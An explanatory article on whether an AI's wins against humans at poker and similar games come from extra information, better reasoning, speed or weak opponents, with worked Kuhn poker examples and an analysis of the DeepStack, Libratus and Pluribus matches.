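# Where an AI's advantage over human opponents comes from: information, reasoning or weak opposition, in games and in markets

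## What can give an AI an advantage over a human opponent?

Computer programs compete against people in poker, Stratego and many other games, and in financial markets. In most of these contests, at least one side lacks some information, such as an opponent's cards, the rank of a piece or another trader's reasons for selling. A program that wins may have known more than the human, made better use of the same facts, moved faster, or faced someone who played badly. The score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the explanations lead to quite different expectations about what else the program could do.

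Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear face up over four betting rounds. A player can match a bet, raise it, or fold, giving up the hand and any chips already in the pot. Suppose a program plays many thousands of hands against a professional and wins the professional's money. The rules hide each player's private cards from the other, so hidden cards alone cannot explain the result.

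### Hidden cards and unequal knowledge

A game has imperfect information when some facts are hidden from some players, as in poker but not in chess, where both players see the whole board. Imperfect information is a property of the game and does not by itself favour either side. Information asymmetry exists between contestants when one knows relevant facts that the other does not. A trader who has read a company's results before publication has this advantage.

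Researchers often use "imperfect information" and "asymmetric information" interchangeably. *DecisionHoldem* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines an imperfect-information game as one "with asymmetric information", and *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes private cards as giving poker players asymmetric information. This is true enough within a single hand, where a player with two aces knows something important that the opponent doesn't. But the opponent also has two private cards, the next deal is as likely to favour one player as the other, and neither begins the match knowing more. If "asymmetry" covers both this situation and that of an insider trading in a market, the word doesn't help explain who wins.

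### Four sources of advantage

The crudest advantage is knowing more than the opponent. In August 2007 Todd Witteles, a Las Vegas poker professional, played online against a newcomer called Greycat who kept making big bets on weak hands. HeraldNet's *Cheating plagues online gambling sites* (2008) reports that Witteles took Greycat for a bad player on a lucky run and lost $15,000. Greycat could see Witteles's private cards through a flaw in the site's software. A player who sees both hands hardly needs to reason about poker. Other players exposed the cheating by finding betting patterns and win rates in the site's records of past hands that pointed to a player who could see everyone's cards.

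The fraud has a newer, mechanical version. In October 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges over poker games in which, it alleged, rigged shuffling machines and special contact lenses read the cards. Fortune (2025) reported that the machines predicted which player had the best hand and that one victim lost $1.8 million. According to the department's indictment, the victims believed they were gambling "on equal footing". Conneller (2026) reported in *Gambino Scion, Alleged NBA Betting Fixer Among Four to Plead Guilty* that four people admitted their involvement in July 2026.

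A reasoning advantage means making better decisions than the opponent from the same information. Suppose a poker pot holds 100 chips, an opponent bets another 100, and a player holds a hand that beats only a bluff. Calling risks 100 chips to win 200. One player works out from the earlier betting that about 40% of such bets are bluffs, so he calls and gains an average of 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20 chips. Another player with the same cards and information folds and gains nothing.

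The 40% is hard to estimate. Moravčík and colleagues explain that the right decision depends on the probabilities of the hands the opponent may hold, which the opponent's past actions partly reveal. What those actions reveal depends on what the opponent believes about the player's own cards, and so on the player's own past actions. Poker players and programmers call the probabilities of a player's possible hands a range.

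An AI can win a game without any strategy by acting faster or more precisely than its opponent. Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa (2015), in *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System*, built a robot hand that wins rock-paper-scissors every time. A camera reads the shape of the human hand every 2 milliseconds. The person takes about 60 milliseconds to form a throw. The robot hand starts to move about 30 milliseconds after the person does and completes the winning shape within another 30, too quickly for the person to notice the delay. Speed gives the robot more information, since it sees the throw before committing to its own, and advantages in speed and information often overlap in this way. Precision matters more in video games, where a program can give exact commands that a person with a mouse can only approximate.

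Weak opposition means opponents who make damaging mistakes that the best available players would avoid. Whenever Witteles signed on to a poker site, he first looked for inexperienced players. A program would probably win at the tables he picked too, but its winnings would be a poor guide to how it would do against Witteles. The counterpart in markets is the noise trader, who trades for reasons unrelated to an asset's value and so loses on average to better-informed traders.

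Some differences between people and machines do not fit neatly under one of these headings. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, list seven ways a match between a human and a machine can be unfair: input, output, experience, knowledge, computing power, psychology and common sense. Unequal input gives one side more information, and unequal output covers differences in reaction time and precision. Fatigue and nerves lead people to make mistakes. Common sense mostly favoured the human, at least in 2019.

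The remaining sources of advantage are experience, stored knowledge and computing power. A program may look up its moves in a table that took weeks to compute, and one could attribute its advantage to more stored knowledge rather than better reasoning. Canaan and colleagues point out that between humans these differences count as skill; people praise a player who knows more about the game or calculates further ahead. It seems reasonable to treat programs the same way, provided the stored knowledge is about the game in general and not the hidden cards in the current hand. On this view, a precomputed strategy is reasoning done in advance. Anyone who takes "reasoning" to mean human-like thinking will find this too generous, and the objection has some force for abilities outside the game.

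### Equilibrium, best response and exploitability

Judging how good a decision is requires a standard of perfect play. Game theory provides one for zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Heads-up poker is zero-sum, apart from any fee the house takes. Rock-paper-scissors is also zero-sum, and is small enough to work out by hand. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0.

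A strategy gives the probability of each available action in every situation a player can face. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a strategy for it needs only three numbers. The equilibrium strategy is to throw rock, paper and scissors at random, each with probability one third. Whatever the opponent throws, a player using this strategy wins, ties and loses a third of the rounds each on average, for an average result of 0. The value of a game is what a player wins on average when both sides play perfectly, and in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that average against any opponent. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, and so is that of heads-up poker if the players take turns in the dealer's seat. Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don't Always Use It* points out that a player can even announce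 the equilibrium strategy beforehand without giving the opponent an advantage.

If the opponent instead throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, paper earns 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round against her, rock earns 0, and scissors lose 0.1. Always throwing paper is therefore the best response, the strategy that wins most against her particular strategy. A strategy's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to the game value, against an opponent who plays the best response to it, so hers is 0.1 per round. Real people have similar leanings. Scientific American cites research showing that players who have just won a round are slightly more likely to repeat the winning throw.

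Exploitative play means deliberately leaving the equilibrium strategy to win more from an opponent's particular mistakes, such as a leaning toward rock. Always throwing paper against that opponent has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who notices can throw scissors and win every round. Throwing paper in one round out of ten, chosen at random, and playing the equilibrium strategy in the rest cuts the worst case to a loss of 0.1 per round, but it also cuts the gain from the rock-leaner to 0.01. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, note that shifting to an exploitative strategy usually exposes a player to exploitation, since the opponent can change too. The former professional Igor Kurganov told Scientific American that he makes fewer of these adjustments against people he thinks are as good as he is.

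In plain rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium player only breaks even on average, even against someone who always throws paper. If the game had a fourth throw that lost to the other three, the equilibrium player would never use it. An opponent who used it one round in ten would lose an average of 0.1 points per round, even if the equilibrium player had not studied her. Poker has many such bad moves. Folding an unbeatable hand is an obvious one, but most are much harder to recognise. This is why Brown and Sandholm can say that equilibrium play merely ties in rock-paper-scissors but wins on average in more complex games when the opponent makes mistakes.

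The robot hand would beat even the player who throws each shape a third of the time. No strategy that commits to a throw before seeing the opponent's can do that. In this game, a steady profit against this equilibrium player therefore proves that the winner sees more or reacts faster.

Poker strategies need randomness for the same reason that rock-paper-scissors strategies do. In the hand with 100 chips in the pot and a bet of 100, suppose the bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or nothing. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling earns (1/3) × 200 − (2/3) × 100 = 0 chips on average, so the caller does equally well by calling or folding. If the bettor bluffs more often, the caller profits by always calling. If the bettor bluffs less often, the caller can always fold, and the bettor wins no extra chips with strong hands. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944, for a simplified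 version of poker, that bluffing is part of optimal play.

### How a program finds such a strategy

Nobody can work out full-scale poker by hand, and programs usually learn it through self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. According to Brown and Sandholm, Pluribus starts by playing at random. After each simulated hand, it reviews one player's decisions and calculates how much better each alternative would have done. It adds up these differences over many hands to get a total called regret, and it becomes more likely to choose actions with higher regret.

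Rock-paper-scissors again shows the arithmetic in the simplest version of the method. One copy throws rock and the other throws paper, so the first copy scores −1. Paper would have tied, an improvement of 1, and scissors would have won, an improvement of 2. In the next round, the first copy therefore throws paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. The other copy adjusts too, so the probabilities keep changing, but their average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium of one third for each throw. The average probabilities also converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games generally.

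Pluribus trained without records of human play and does not adapt its strategy to the people at the table, so its winnings cannot come from having studied their habits. Commercial programs called solvers, which compute near-equilibrium strategies for poker, have since made similar analysis available to human professionals, who study with them.

The guarantee of equilibrium play does not extend to games with three or more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, and players who each pick one independently will probably not end up evenly spaced. For six-player poker, they aimed to beat strong humans consistently rather than meet a theoretical target.

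### Poker win rates

Stakes differ from table to table, so players count their winnings in big blinds. The big blind is a bet that one player must make before seeing any cards. In a heads-up (two-player) game, the other player must bet a small blind of half that size. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand), while players more often use big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100). A rate of 10 mbb/hand equals 1 bb/100.

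Moravčík and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a professional should aim to win at least 50 mbb/hand. With a $100 big blind, that is $5 a hand, or $500 per hundred hands. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/hand, the average of 1,000 when posting the big blind and 500 when posting the small one. A player who loses more than that would do better to fold every hand. Exploitability in poker is also measured in mbb/hand.

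Luck makes all of these figures harder to interpret. The better player can easily lose a short match because of bad cards, and according to Moravčík and colleagues, even 80,000 hands may be too few to show which of two players is better when their skill differs considerably.

### Reasoning advantage and weak opposition together

In a game like heads-up poker, good reasoning and weak opposition cannot be fully separated as explanations for a program's success. Even the best possible reasoner only breaks even on average against a perfect opponent, so any chips a program wins on average through reasoning are chips its opponents lose by playing imperfectly.

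If the best human players make the same mistakes as the AI's opponents, the AI has a reasoning advantage over human players in general. If the best players would have avoided those mistakes, the AI's win rate is partly due to the weakness of the opponents it happened to face. With the right measurements, one can separate these two contributions to the win rate by simple subtraction, but such measurements are often missing.

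Knowing what produced a machine's win against people at poker, Stratego or trading only partly settles what the win indicates about its ability elsewhere. Canaan and colleagues take up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's observation that people infer competence from performance. Somebody who watches a program beat the world's best Go player expects it to manage on a board of another size, but most of the techniques behind such programs could not do that without retraining. Canaan and colleagues conclude that success in any single game cannot establish human-level intelligence. Their examples were systems built for particular games, however, and a system that learned poker along with a thousand other tasks would need a separate argument.

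They also observe that an advantage that looks unfair in a game may be desirable outside it. Winning through fast reactions reveals little about a program's judgment. But the program may keep its advantage where reaction speed matters, as on a stock exchange, and lose it in a negotiation by letter.

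## How can a win be divided between information, reasoning and the opponent's mistakes?

In a two-player zero-sum game, an AI's average score against a given opponent is the sum of four amounts with different causes. Let V be the value of the game to the AI when both sides have equal information. If the AI also sees something its opponent does not, the two are really playing a different game, with a value of its own, W. An opponent who makes mistakes may lose more than W even if the AI simply plays its equilibrium strategy for that game. Call the AI's average in that case E, and the average it actually achieves A. Then

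A = V + (W − V) + (E − W) + (A − E)

Everything on the right side cancels except A, so the equation holds for any two players. W − V is the rise in value from the AI's extra information. E − W is what the opponent loses against equilibrium play. It cannot be negative, because equilibrium play guarantees at least W. A − E is what the AI gains by departing from equilibrium, or loses if those departures are mistakes.

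No single term measures reasoning, because a program needs reasoning both to find an equilibrium strategy, which gains E − W, and to choose profitable departures from it. Both terms also depend on how weak the opposition is.

Dutch law requires a licence for games of chance but not for games of skill, so measuring a game's skill level has a legal use. *Skill and Strategy in Games* (Dreef, 2005) does this by comparing the results of three players: a beginner, an optimal player, and an optimal player who knows in advance how the cards will fall. The gap between the first two shows the influence of skill, and the gap between the last two shows the influence of chance.

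### Kuhn poker

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn analysed a poker game small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts in an ante of one chip and gets one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player either bets one chip or checks, which means betting nothing. After a check, the second player can bet or check too. If both check, the player with the higher card wins the antes. A player who faces a bet can fold and lose the ante, or call, and after a call the player with the higher card wins two chips from the other.

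Suppose the AI plays second. In equilibrium, it always bets after a check and calls a bet with the king. With the queen, it checks after a check and calls a bet one time in three. With the jack, it bluffs one time in three after a check and folds to any bet. The first player has many equilibrium strategies. In the simplest, she always checks first, then calls a bet every time with the king, one time in three with the queen and never with the jack.

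There are six equally likely deals, so the AI's average is the sum of its results on them divided by six. The table gives those results in chips for five matches. The "queen-bettor" is an opponent who always bets the queen, checks her other cards, calls with the king and folds the jack.

| Opponent's card / AI's card | Neither side peeks, both perfect | AI peeks, opponent knows | AI peeks in secret | AI plays equilibrium against the queen-bettor | AI plays best response to the queen-bettor |
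|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J / Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| J / K | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q / J | −2/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Q / K | 4/3 | 5/3 | 4/3 | 2 | 2 |
| K / J | −4/3 | −1 | −1 | −4/3 | −1 |
| K / Q | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Average per hand | 1/18 | 2/18 | 4/18 | 2/18 | 3/18 |

With perfect play on both sides, the AI wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, only because it acts second. This advantage cancels out over a match if the players alternate seats.

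If the AI can see its opponent's card and she knows it, the AI stops bluffing when she has the king, so she calls with the queen two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. When both adjust perfectly, the AI averages 2/18, so its extra information is worth 1/18.

An AI that cannot peek also averages 2/18 when it plays its equilibrium strategy against the queen-bettor. Betting the queen is a mistake because a jack folds and a king calls, so she risks a second chip without ever winning one. Both scores of 2/18 include 1/18 for the seat. The other 1/18 comes from seeing a hidden card in one case and from the opponent's bad bet in the other, and nobody could tell which from the score alone.

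The AI can do better against the queen-bettor. Since she bets every queen, a check means that she holds a jack or a king. If the AI has the jack, she must have the king, so bluffing is pointless. If the AI stops bluffing, its average rises to 3/18, with 1/18 from the seat, 1/18 from her mistake and 1/18 from dropping the bluff. But if she notices the change, she could bet her kings, check her queens and fold them to every bet, which could lower the AI's average to −1/18, or 2/18 below the value of the game.

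The formula is harder to apply when the AI peeks in secret. Suppose the opponent plays her usual equilibrium strategy, unaware that the AI can see her card, and the AI bluffs with the jack whenever she has the queen. The AI wins 4/18. The formula assigns 1/18 to the seat, 1/18 to information and 2/18 to her departure from equilibrium, because an opponent who knew about the peeking would call more often. But she has made no mistake in the game she thinks she is playing, so it seems fairer to attribute the whole 3/18 above the seat's value to information. W − V measures the value of information that the opponent knows the AI has, and keeping it secret can make it worth more. Witteles was in the same position as this opponent when he played Greycat.

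If she found out and called every bet with the queen, the same bluffs would bring the AI's average down to 0. Even though it saw both cards in every hand, the AI would earn less than it could have guaranteed without seeing hers.

### The choice of equilibrium

The second player in Kuhn poker has only one equilibrium strategy, but in many games each side has several, and the split depends on which one is the reference. For example, if the AI plays first in Kuhn poker, the value of the game to it is −1/18. One of its equilibrium strategies is to start by checking every hand. Another is to bet every king and a third of its jacks, and to call with the queen two-thirds of the time.

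Suppose the opponent plays perfectly except that she calls bets with the jack, which can never win. An AI that checks every hand gives her no chance to make this mistake and still averages −1/18. An AI that always bets the king wins an extra chip when it holds the king and she holds the jack. This happens in one deal in six, so the AI gains 3/18 and averages 2/18. The 3/18 counts as the opponent's loss against equilibrium play if the king-betting strategy is the reference, and as a profitable departure if the checking strategy is, but the two terms always add up to 3/18.

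A game can have several equilibrium strategies, so the boundary between the human's bad play and the AI's exploitation of it depends partly on which one we choose as the reference. In full-scale poker, nobody has an exact equilibrium strategy to use. The choice of equilibrium doesn't affect the information term, because a zero-sum game has the same value at every equilibrium.

### Two kinds of mistake

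*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) divides mistakes in games like poker into two types. An expected-value mistake is an action that a perfect player would never take and that loses chips on average against a perfect opponent, such as betting first with a queen in Kuhn poker. A frequency mistake is taking an action too often or too rarely when a perfect player would sometimes take it. Plain rock-paper-scissors has only frequency mistakes, such as throwing rock 40% of the time.

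An equilibrium player wins nothing from frequency mistakes, in which an opponent mixes the right actions in the wrong proportions. When a perfect player mixes two actions against the equilibrium player, both must earn the same, because otherwise she would drop the worse one. An opponent who mixes them in other proportions therefore earns just as much on average.

A first player in Kuhn poker who always checks first should call with the queen a third of the time. If she never calls with it, her extra folds against an AI playing its equilibrium strategy save her chips when the AI has the king and lose her the same amount on average when it is bluffing with the jack, so the AI still averages 1/18. If the AI bluffs with every jack instead, it averages 3/18, which equals the best score against the queen-bettor. But here the opponent's mistake loses her nothing against equilibrium play, and the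 AI earns the entire extra 2/18 by departing from it.

Provost and colleagues test programs by having them play heads-up poker against a near-equilibrium program that does not adapt to them. The researchers note that the win rates reflect only expected-value mistakes, so a program could lose very little in this test and still be highly exploitable.

A program has to observe its opponent's play to find frequency mistakes. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, call equilibrium play a "pessimistic" solution because it does not exploit the individual weaknesses of human players. Games against people last a few hundred hands at most, so they used Kuhn poker to study how quickly a program can learn these weaknesses. The score is little help in such a short match, because even after 500 hands of Kuhn poker the average result has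 a standard error of about 1/18 of a chip, as large as most of the differences discussed here. Researchers have since trained poker programs specifically to exploit opponents.

### When knowing more can hurt

In the formula, W − V counts as a gain, and in a two-player zero-sum game it can never be negative. Before the AI got its extra information, it had a strategy that guaranteed at least V whatever the opponent did. It can still play that strategy by ignoring the extra information. The opponent has no new options, since she knows nothing more about the cards. Even if she knows that the AI is better informed, she cannot push it below V unless it misuses its information, as the reckless bluffer did.

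In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell proved that, for a single decision-maker, one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is equivalent to a copy of the first with noise added. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, restate this theorem and describe a counterpart for zero-sum games, which the economist Marcin Pęski proved. Roughly, one arrangement of information is at least as good for a player as another in every such game exactly when it gives him more information and his opponent less. Gossner and Mertens (2020), in *The Value of Information in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that if two arrangements are not informationally equivalent, they give different values in at least one zero-sum game.

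Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) showed in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* that when only one player receives information, the only general rule is that more of it never lowers the game's value to her. The gain can be anywhere from almost nothing to almost everything at stake, so each game needs its own calculation.

Information that both players receive can leave one of them worse off. In an example equivalent to one from Lehrer and Rosenberg, two players each choose left or right at the same time. The game has two versions. In either version, player 1 wins a point from player 2 if both players choose left. In the second, he also wins a point if both choose right. All other results score zero. If the versions are equally likely and neither player knows which one it is, player 1 wins 1/3 of a point on average. If only he knows, he wins 1/2. If both know,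 he wins 1/4, less than when neither did, because player 2 can now safely choose right in the first version.

Dreef and Borm (2003), in *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games*, find the same pattern in a three-card poker game where only the first player can bet. They imagine that a player pays someone to hold up a mirror behind the opponent's back, which reveals the opponent's card. The game is worth 1/18 to the first player if neither player has a mirror, 1/9 if only the first player has one and the opponent knows about it, and 0 if both have one. A program may therefore be worse off if it shares its discoveries with its opponent.

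Outside zero-sum games, even private information can hurt the player who has it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel take an example from Bassan and colleagues. One player guesses aloud whether a hidden card is red or black, then a second player guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the opposite colour and each wins $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2.

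Both players do worse even if only the first sees the card, provided the second knows that he has. Her best choice is then to copy his guess, so he gets $2 instead of the $3 he would have averaged by not looking. The argument that a player can always ignore information fails here because she reacts to his having looked, whatever he does with what he saw, and her reaction hurts them both. In a zero-sum game, anything she does to hurt him helps her, and the payoff he can guarantee himself already allows for the worst she can do. Insurance is a familiar example, associated with the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Once everyone knows whose house will burn down, nobody can buy fire insurance, and cautious owners are worse off than when nobody knew.

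### Can computation count as information?

A mirror that showed the queen-bettor's card would not help an AI that understands her betting. Such an AI knows that she bets only with a queen, so if it holds a jack or a king, it can work out her card from whether she bets or checks. If it holds the queen, it cannot tell whether she has the jack or the king, but it would check against either. It therefore wins 3/18, the same as an AI that could see her card. One might object that this leaves no distinction between information and reasoning, since a player who works out a hidden card knows as much as one who sees it.

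Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) make this objection precise in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their main example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In standard information theory, which ignores limits on computation, the messages contain as much information about her plans before decryption as after. But someone who cannot break the code learns practically nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to an observer, as how much the data reduces the smallest average error achievable with the prediction methods available to that observer. They measure error by how improbable the prediction made the true answer.

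In the queen-bettor's game, if the AI holds the king, its opponent is equally likely to have the jack or the queen, which is one bit of uncertainty. A player who connects bets with cards gets a full bit of usable information from the opponent's action, while a player whose methods treat betting as noise gets none. By this measure, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. The definition also requires that an observer can always ignore the data, so extra data can never make its best predictions worse. The guarantee in zero-sum games also depends on being able to ignore information.

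*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to programs that learn by playing themselves. AlphaZero mastered chess from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm take little space to write down, so standard theory implies that the trained program contains hardly any information, yet it stores megabytes of chess knowledge. Finzi and colleagues resolve this by limiting the observer's computing time. Among programs that run within that limit, they choose the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the program's length and the surprise that remains. The program's length measures the structure that the observer can learn, which they call epiplexity, and the remaining surprise measures what looks random to the observer.

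Computation does not always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the output of three cellular automata, rows of cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. The rules were almost equally short and ran for the same number of steps. The models could predict one rule's output almost at once and never learned to predict another's. Only the third rule's output had structure that the models kept learning as training went on.

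The objection can be made more general. Gossner (2010) proved in *Ability and knowledge* that any increase in the strategies available to a player can be redescribed as an increase in what the player knows. A table of strategies and payoffs therefore cannot show whether an advantage came from knowledge or ability. Telling them apart requires looking at where the player's facts came from.

A workable test is to imagine an opponent with the same data as the AI and unlimited computing power. If she could have reached the same conclusion, the AI had a reasoning advantage, and if not, it had an information advantage. Reading the queen-bettor's bets is a reasoning advantage, because anyone in the second seat could have done it. Peeking is an information advantage, because against a perfect opponent no amount of calculation from one's own card and the betting earns the extra 1/18. Xu and colleagues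 prove a related result, that data statistically independent of an answer carry no usable information about it, however powerful the observer. The four-part formula already follows this test, because V and W assume perfect players with unlimited computing power, so any advantage from better calculation appears in E − W or A − E.

The test is harder to apply when a player can compute facts that are supposed to be hidden. Suppose a poker site shuffles with a weak random-number generator, and a program works out the opponent's cards from the ones it has already seen. Both players had the same data, so the test counts this as reasoning, though most poker players would call it peeking. Which label is right depends on whether "the game" means poker with a truly random shuffle or poker as that site dealt it, and one has to choose between these before dividing the win.

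The same problem arises in markets. A trading program may legitimately turn public filings into knowledge that no other trader has. Its advantage comes from better reasoning about the same documents, but the people who trade with it face much the same risk as if it had private information.

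## Did poker programs beat professionals by better play or because the opposition was weak?

Moravčík and colleagues report that in 2015 a team of professionals beat a program called Claudico at heads-up no-limit hold'em by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Within two years, DeepStack and Libratus had beaten professionals at the same game by wider margins, and in 2019 the designers of Pluribus reported wins at six-player tables. By then, another program, Cepheus, had practically solved a simpler two-player form of hold'em. DeepStack, Libratus, Pluribus and Cepheus all use versions of the same method, which takes no account of who the opponent is.

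### How the programs find a strategy

The method, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), applies the regret calculation from rock-paper-scissors separately to each decision a player can face in a game with several moves. Kuhn poker is an example small enough to follow by hand. Two copies of a program play each other, and the copy that moves first holds the jack and can check or bluff.

On the first pass, both copies make every decision by coin toss. If the first copy bluffs, it wins 1 chip when the other folds and loses 2 when the other calls, for an average of −0.5. If it checks, it loses 1 chip when the other checks too. When the other bets, the first copy folds or calls at random and loses 1.5 on average, so checking averages −1.25. Choosing between bluffing and checking by coin toss averages −0.875. Bluffing would have done 0.375 better than that average, and checking 0.375 worse.

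On the second pass, the first copy therefore bluffs with every jack. But the other copy has also learned, and now calls with both the queen and the king, so every bluff loses 2, whereas checking and then folding would have lost 1. The total regret over both passes is 0.375 for bluffing and 0.625 for checking, so on the third pass the first copy bluffs with 37.5% of its jacks. In equilibrium, the first player bluffs with at most a third of its jacks, and the copy's average bluffing rate over many passes settles in that range.

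CFR is called "counterfactual" because it weights the regrets at each decision by how often the cards and the opponent's play would lead there if the player did everything possible to reach it. The program therefore keeps improving its play in situations that its current strategy avoids.

Cepheus used a faster version of CFR on heads-up limit hold'em, in which every bet has a fixed size. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* puts that game at about 10^13 decision points, few enough for a computer to work through them all. Cepheus doesn't depend on weak opponents, because its nearly perfect strategy loses almost nothing on average to any opponent.

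No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points. Programs like Claudico solved a much smaller game, in which similar hands and similar bets are treated as identical, and then matched each real hand and bet to its closest equivalent in that game. Rounding a $101 bet to $100 does little harm, but rounding a $150 bet to $100 or $200 can do a lot. Moravčík and colleagues think this loss of detail is probably why such programs remained weaker than expert humans.

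### Re-solving during play

DeepStack and Libratus fill in the missing detail by computing a new strategy for the current situation. Chess programs similarly look a few moves ahead and estimate the value of each position they could reach, but this procedure fails when information is hidden. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm show why with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first and keeps the choice secret. If a program assumes that the second player will answer with the equilibrium mixture, then rock, paper and scissors all appear to be worth 0. By that estimate, always throwing rock is as good as any other strategy, but an opponent who notices can beat it by throwing paper. In poker, likewise, a position's value depends on how often the program would have reached it with each possible hand.

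DeepStack therefore keeps two lists during each hand. One is its range, the probability of each pair of cards it might hold given its play so far. The other is a limit on how much the opponent can expect to win from here on with each pair she might hold. When DeepStack has to act, it uses CFR to solve the rest of the game within those limits. It picks an action using the resulting probabilities, discards the solution and updates the lists.

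Early in a hand, solving the game to the end would take too long, so neural networks estimate the value of later positions. Moravčík and colleagues trained these networks on millions of randomly generated poker situations and no human games. They prove that the method can get arbitrarily close to equilibrium, given good enough estimates and enough computation. The proof does not strictly cover the program that played the professionals, because that program considered only a few bet sizes so that it could act within seconds.

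Libratus follows a precomputed strategy, the blueprint, for the first two betting rounds and usually re-solves from the third, computing a new strategy during play. In the calculation, the opponent receives a random hand and can either play on against the new strategy or take what that hand was worth under the blueprint. She will play on with any hand that is worth more against the new strategy, so the solver has to correct that strategy. Brown and Sandholm measured the improvement against Baby Tartanian8, the best earlier program. The blueprint alone lost to it by 8 ± 15 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is about even. With re-solving, Libratus won by 63 ± 28.

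Pluribus usually doesn't search to the end of a hand. Where its search stops, it assumes that each player can continue in one of four ways, using either the blueprint strategy it computed in advance or a version of that strategy that favors folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced strategy, like always throwing rock in rock-paper-scissors, then does badly in the search because the other players can adapt to it. Before Pluribus acts, it also calculates what it would do with every hand it could hold, so that its bets reveal as little as possible about the hand it has. Computing the blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which Brown and Sandholm estimate would cost $144.

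None of this requires a model of the opponent. DeepStack can update its lists without knowing the opponent's last action. Libratus is a partial exception. Overnight it computed responses to some of the first-round bet sizes its opponents had used most during the day. Brown and Sandholm write that "to a first approximation" it did not exploit opponents, since the new responses were equilibrium strategies that would work against anybody. They concede that one variant, which assumed the opponent would bet only the new size, could count as exploitative. Libratus used it only when the opponent bet that size most of the time.

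The professionals could study how the programs played. In the Pluribus match, each player kept the same alias for all 12 days, so the professionals could track everyone's habits, but Pluribus did not adjust its play to theirs.

### Who the professionals were

The International Federation of Poker recruited DeepStack's opponents, 33 self-described professionals from 17 countries, through its national member organisations. Each had four weeks in late 2016 to play 3,000 hands online, with up to four games running at once. Only 11 players completed their hands, and the best three of them won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

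Libratus played four heads-up specialists (Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou) for 20 days in January 2017. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the four split another $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst of them.

Thirteen professionals, including all four of Libratus's opponents, took turns playing Pluribus, five at a time. Each of the thirteen had won more than $1 million at poker. They shared $50,000, each earning between 40 cents and $1.60 a hand depending on their results. In a separate match, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Each was paid $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000.

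In the results table, the Pluribus figure for chips actually won comes from *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026). The standard errors for DeepStack and Libratus are rough conversions of the published error margins and p-value.

| Match | Hands | Program's win rate (mbb/hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack against 33 professionals, chips won | 44,852 | 492 | 112 |
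| The same match, adjusted for luck | 44,852 | 486 | 20 |
| Libratus against four heads-up specialists | 120,000 | 147 | 40 |
| Pluribus against five professionals at a time, chips won | 10,000 | −70 | 88 |
| The same match, adjusted for luck | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional, adjusted for luck | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

### Why DeepStack's 486 is not better than Libratus's 147

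DeepStack won at more than three times Libratus's rate, but its opponents varied widely in skill. It used the same strategy against all 33, so the differences between their results come from the players themselves and from whatever luck the adjustment missed. Among the 11 who finished, adjusted losses ranged from 70 mbb/hand, for the winner Martin Sturc, to 1,009. Two of the finishers lost about 1,000, clearly more than the 750 they would have lost by folding every hand. The 22 who did not finish lost an average of about 742 over their 11,852 hands, roughly the same as if they had folded every hand.

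Brown and Sandholm point out that these players were not heads-up specialists. A professional who usually sits at a full table, where it is right to fold most hands, has to play very differently against a single opponent. Most of these players also had little to gain, since anyone well behind the leaders had no realistic chance of a prize.

The four best finishers lost an average of 126 mbb/hand to DeepStack, close to the specialists' 147 against Libratus. Choosing them by their results makes them look better than they were, because some were probably lucky in ways the adjustment missed. As a rough estimate, the rest of DeepStack's overall win rate, about 360 mbb/hand or three-quarters of the total, came from weaker players making mistakes that these four did not.

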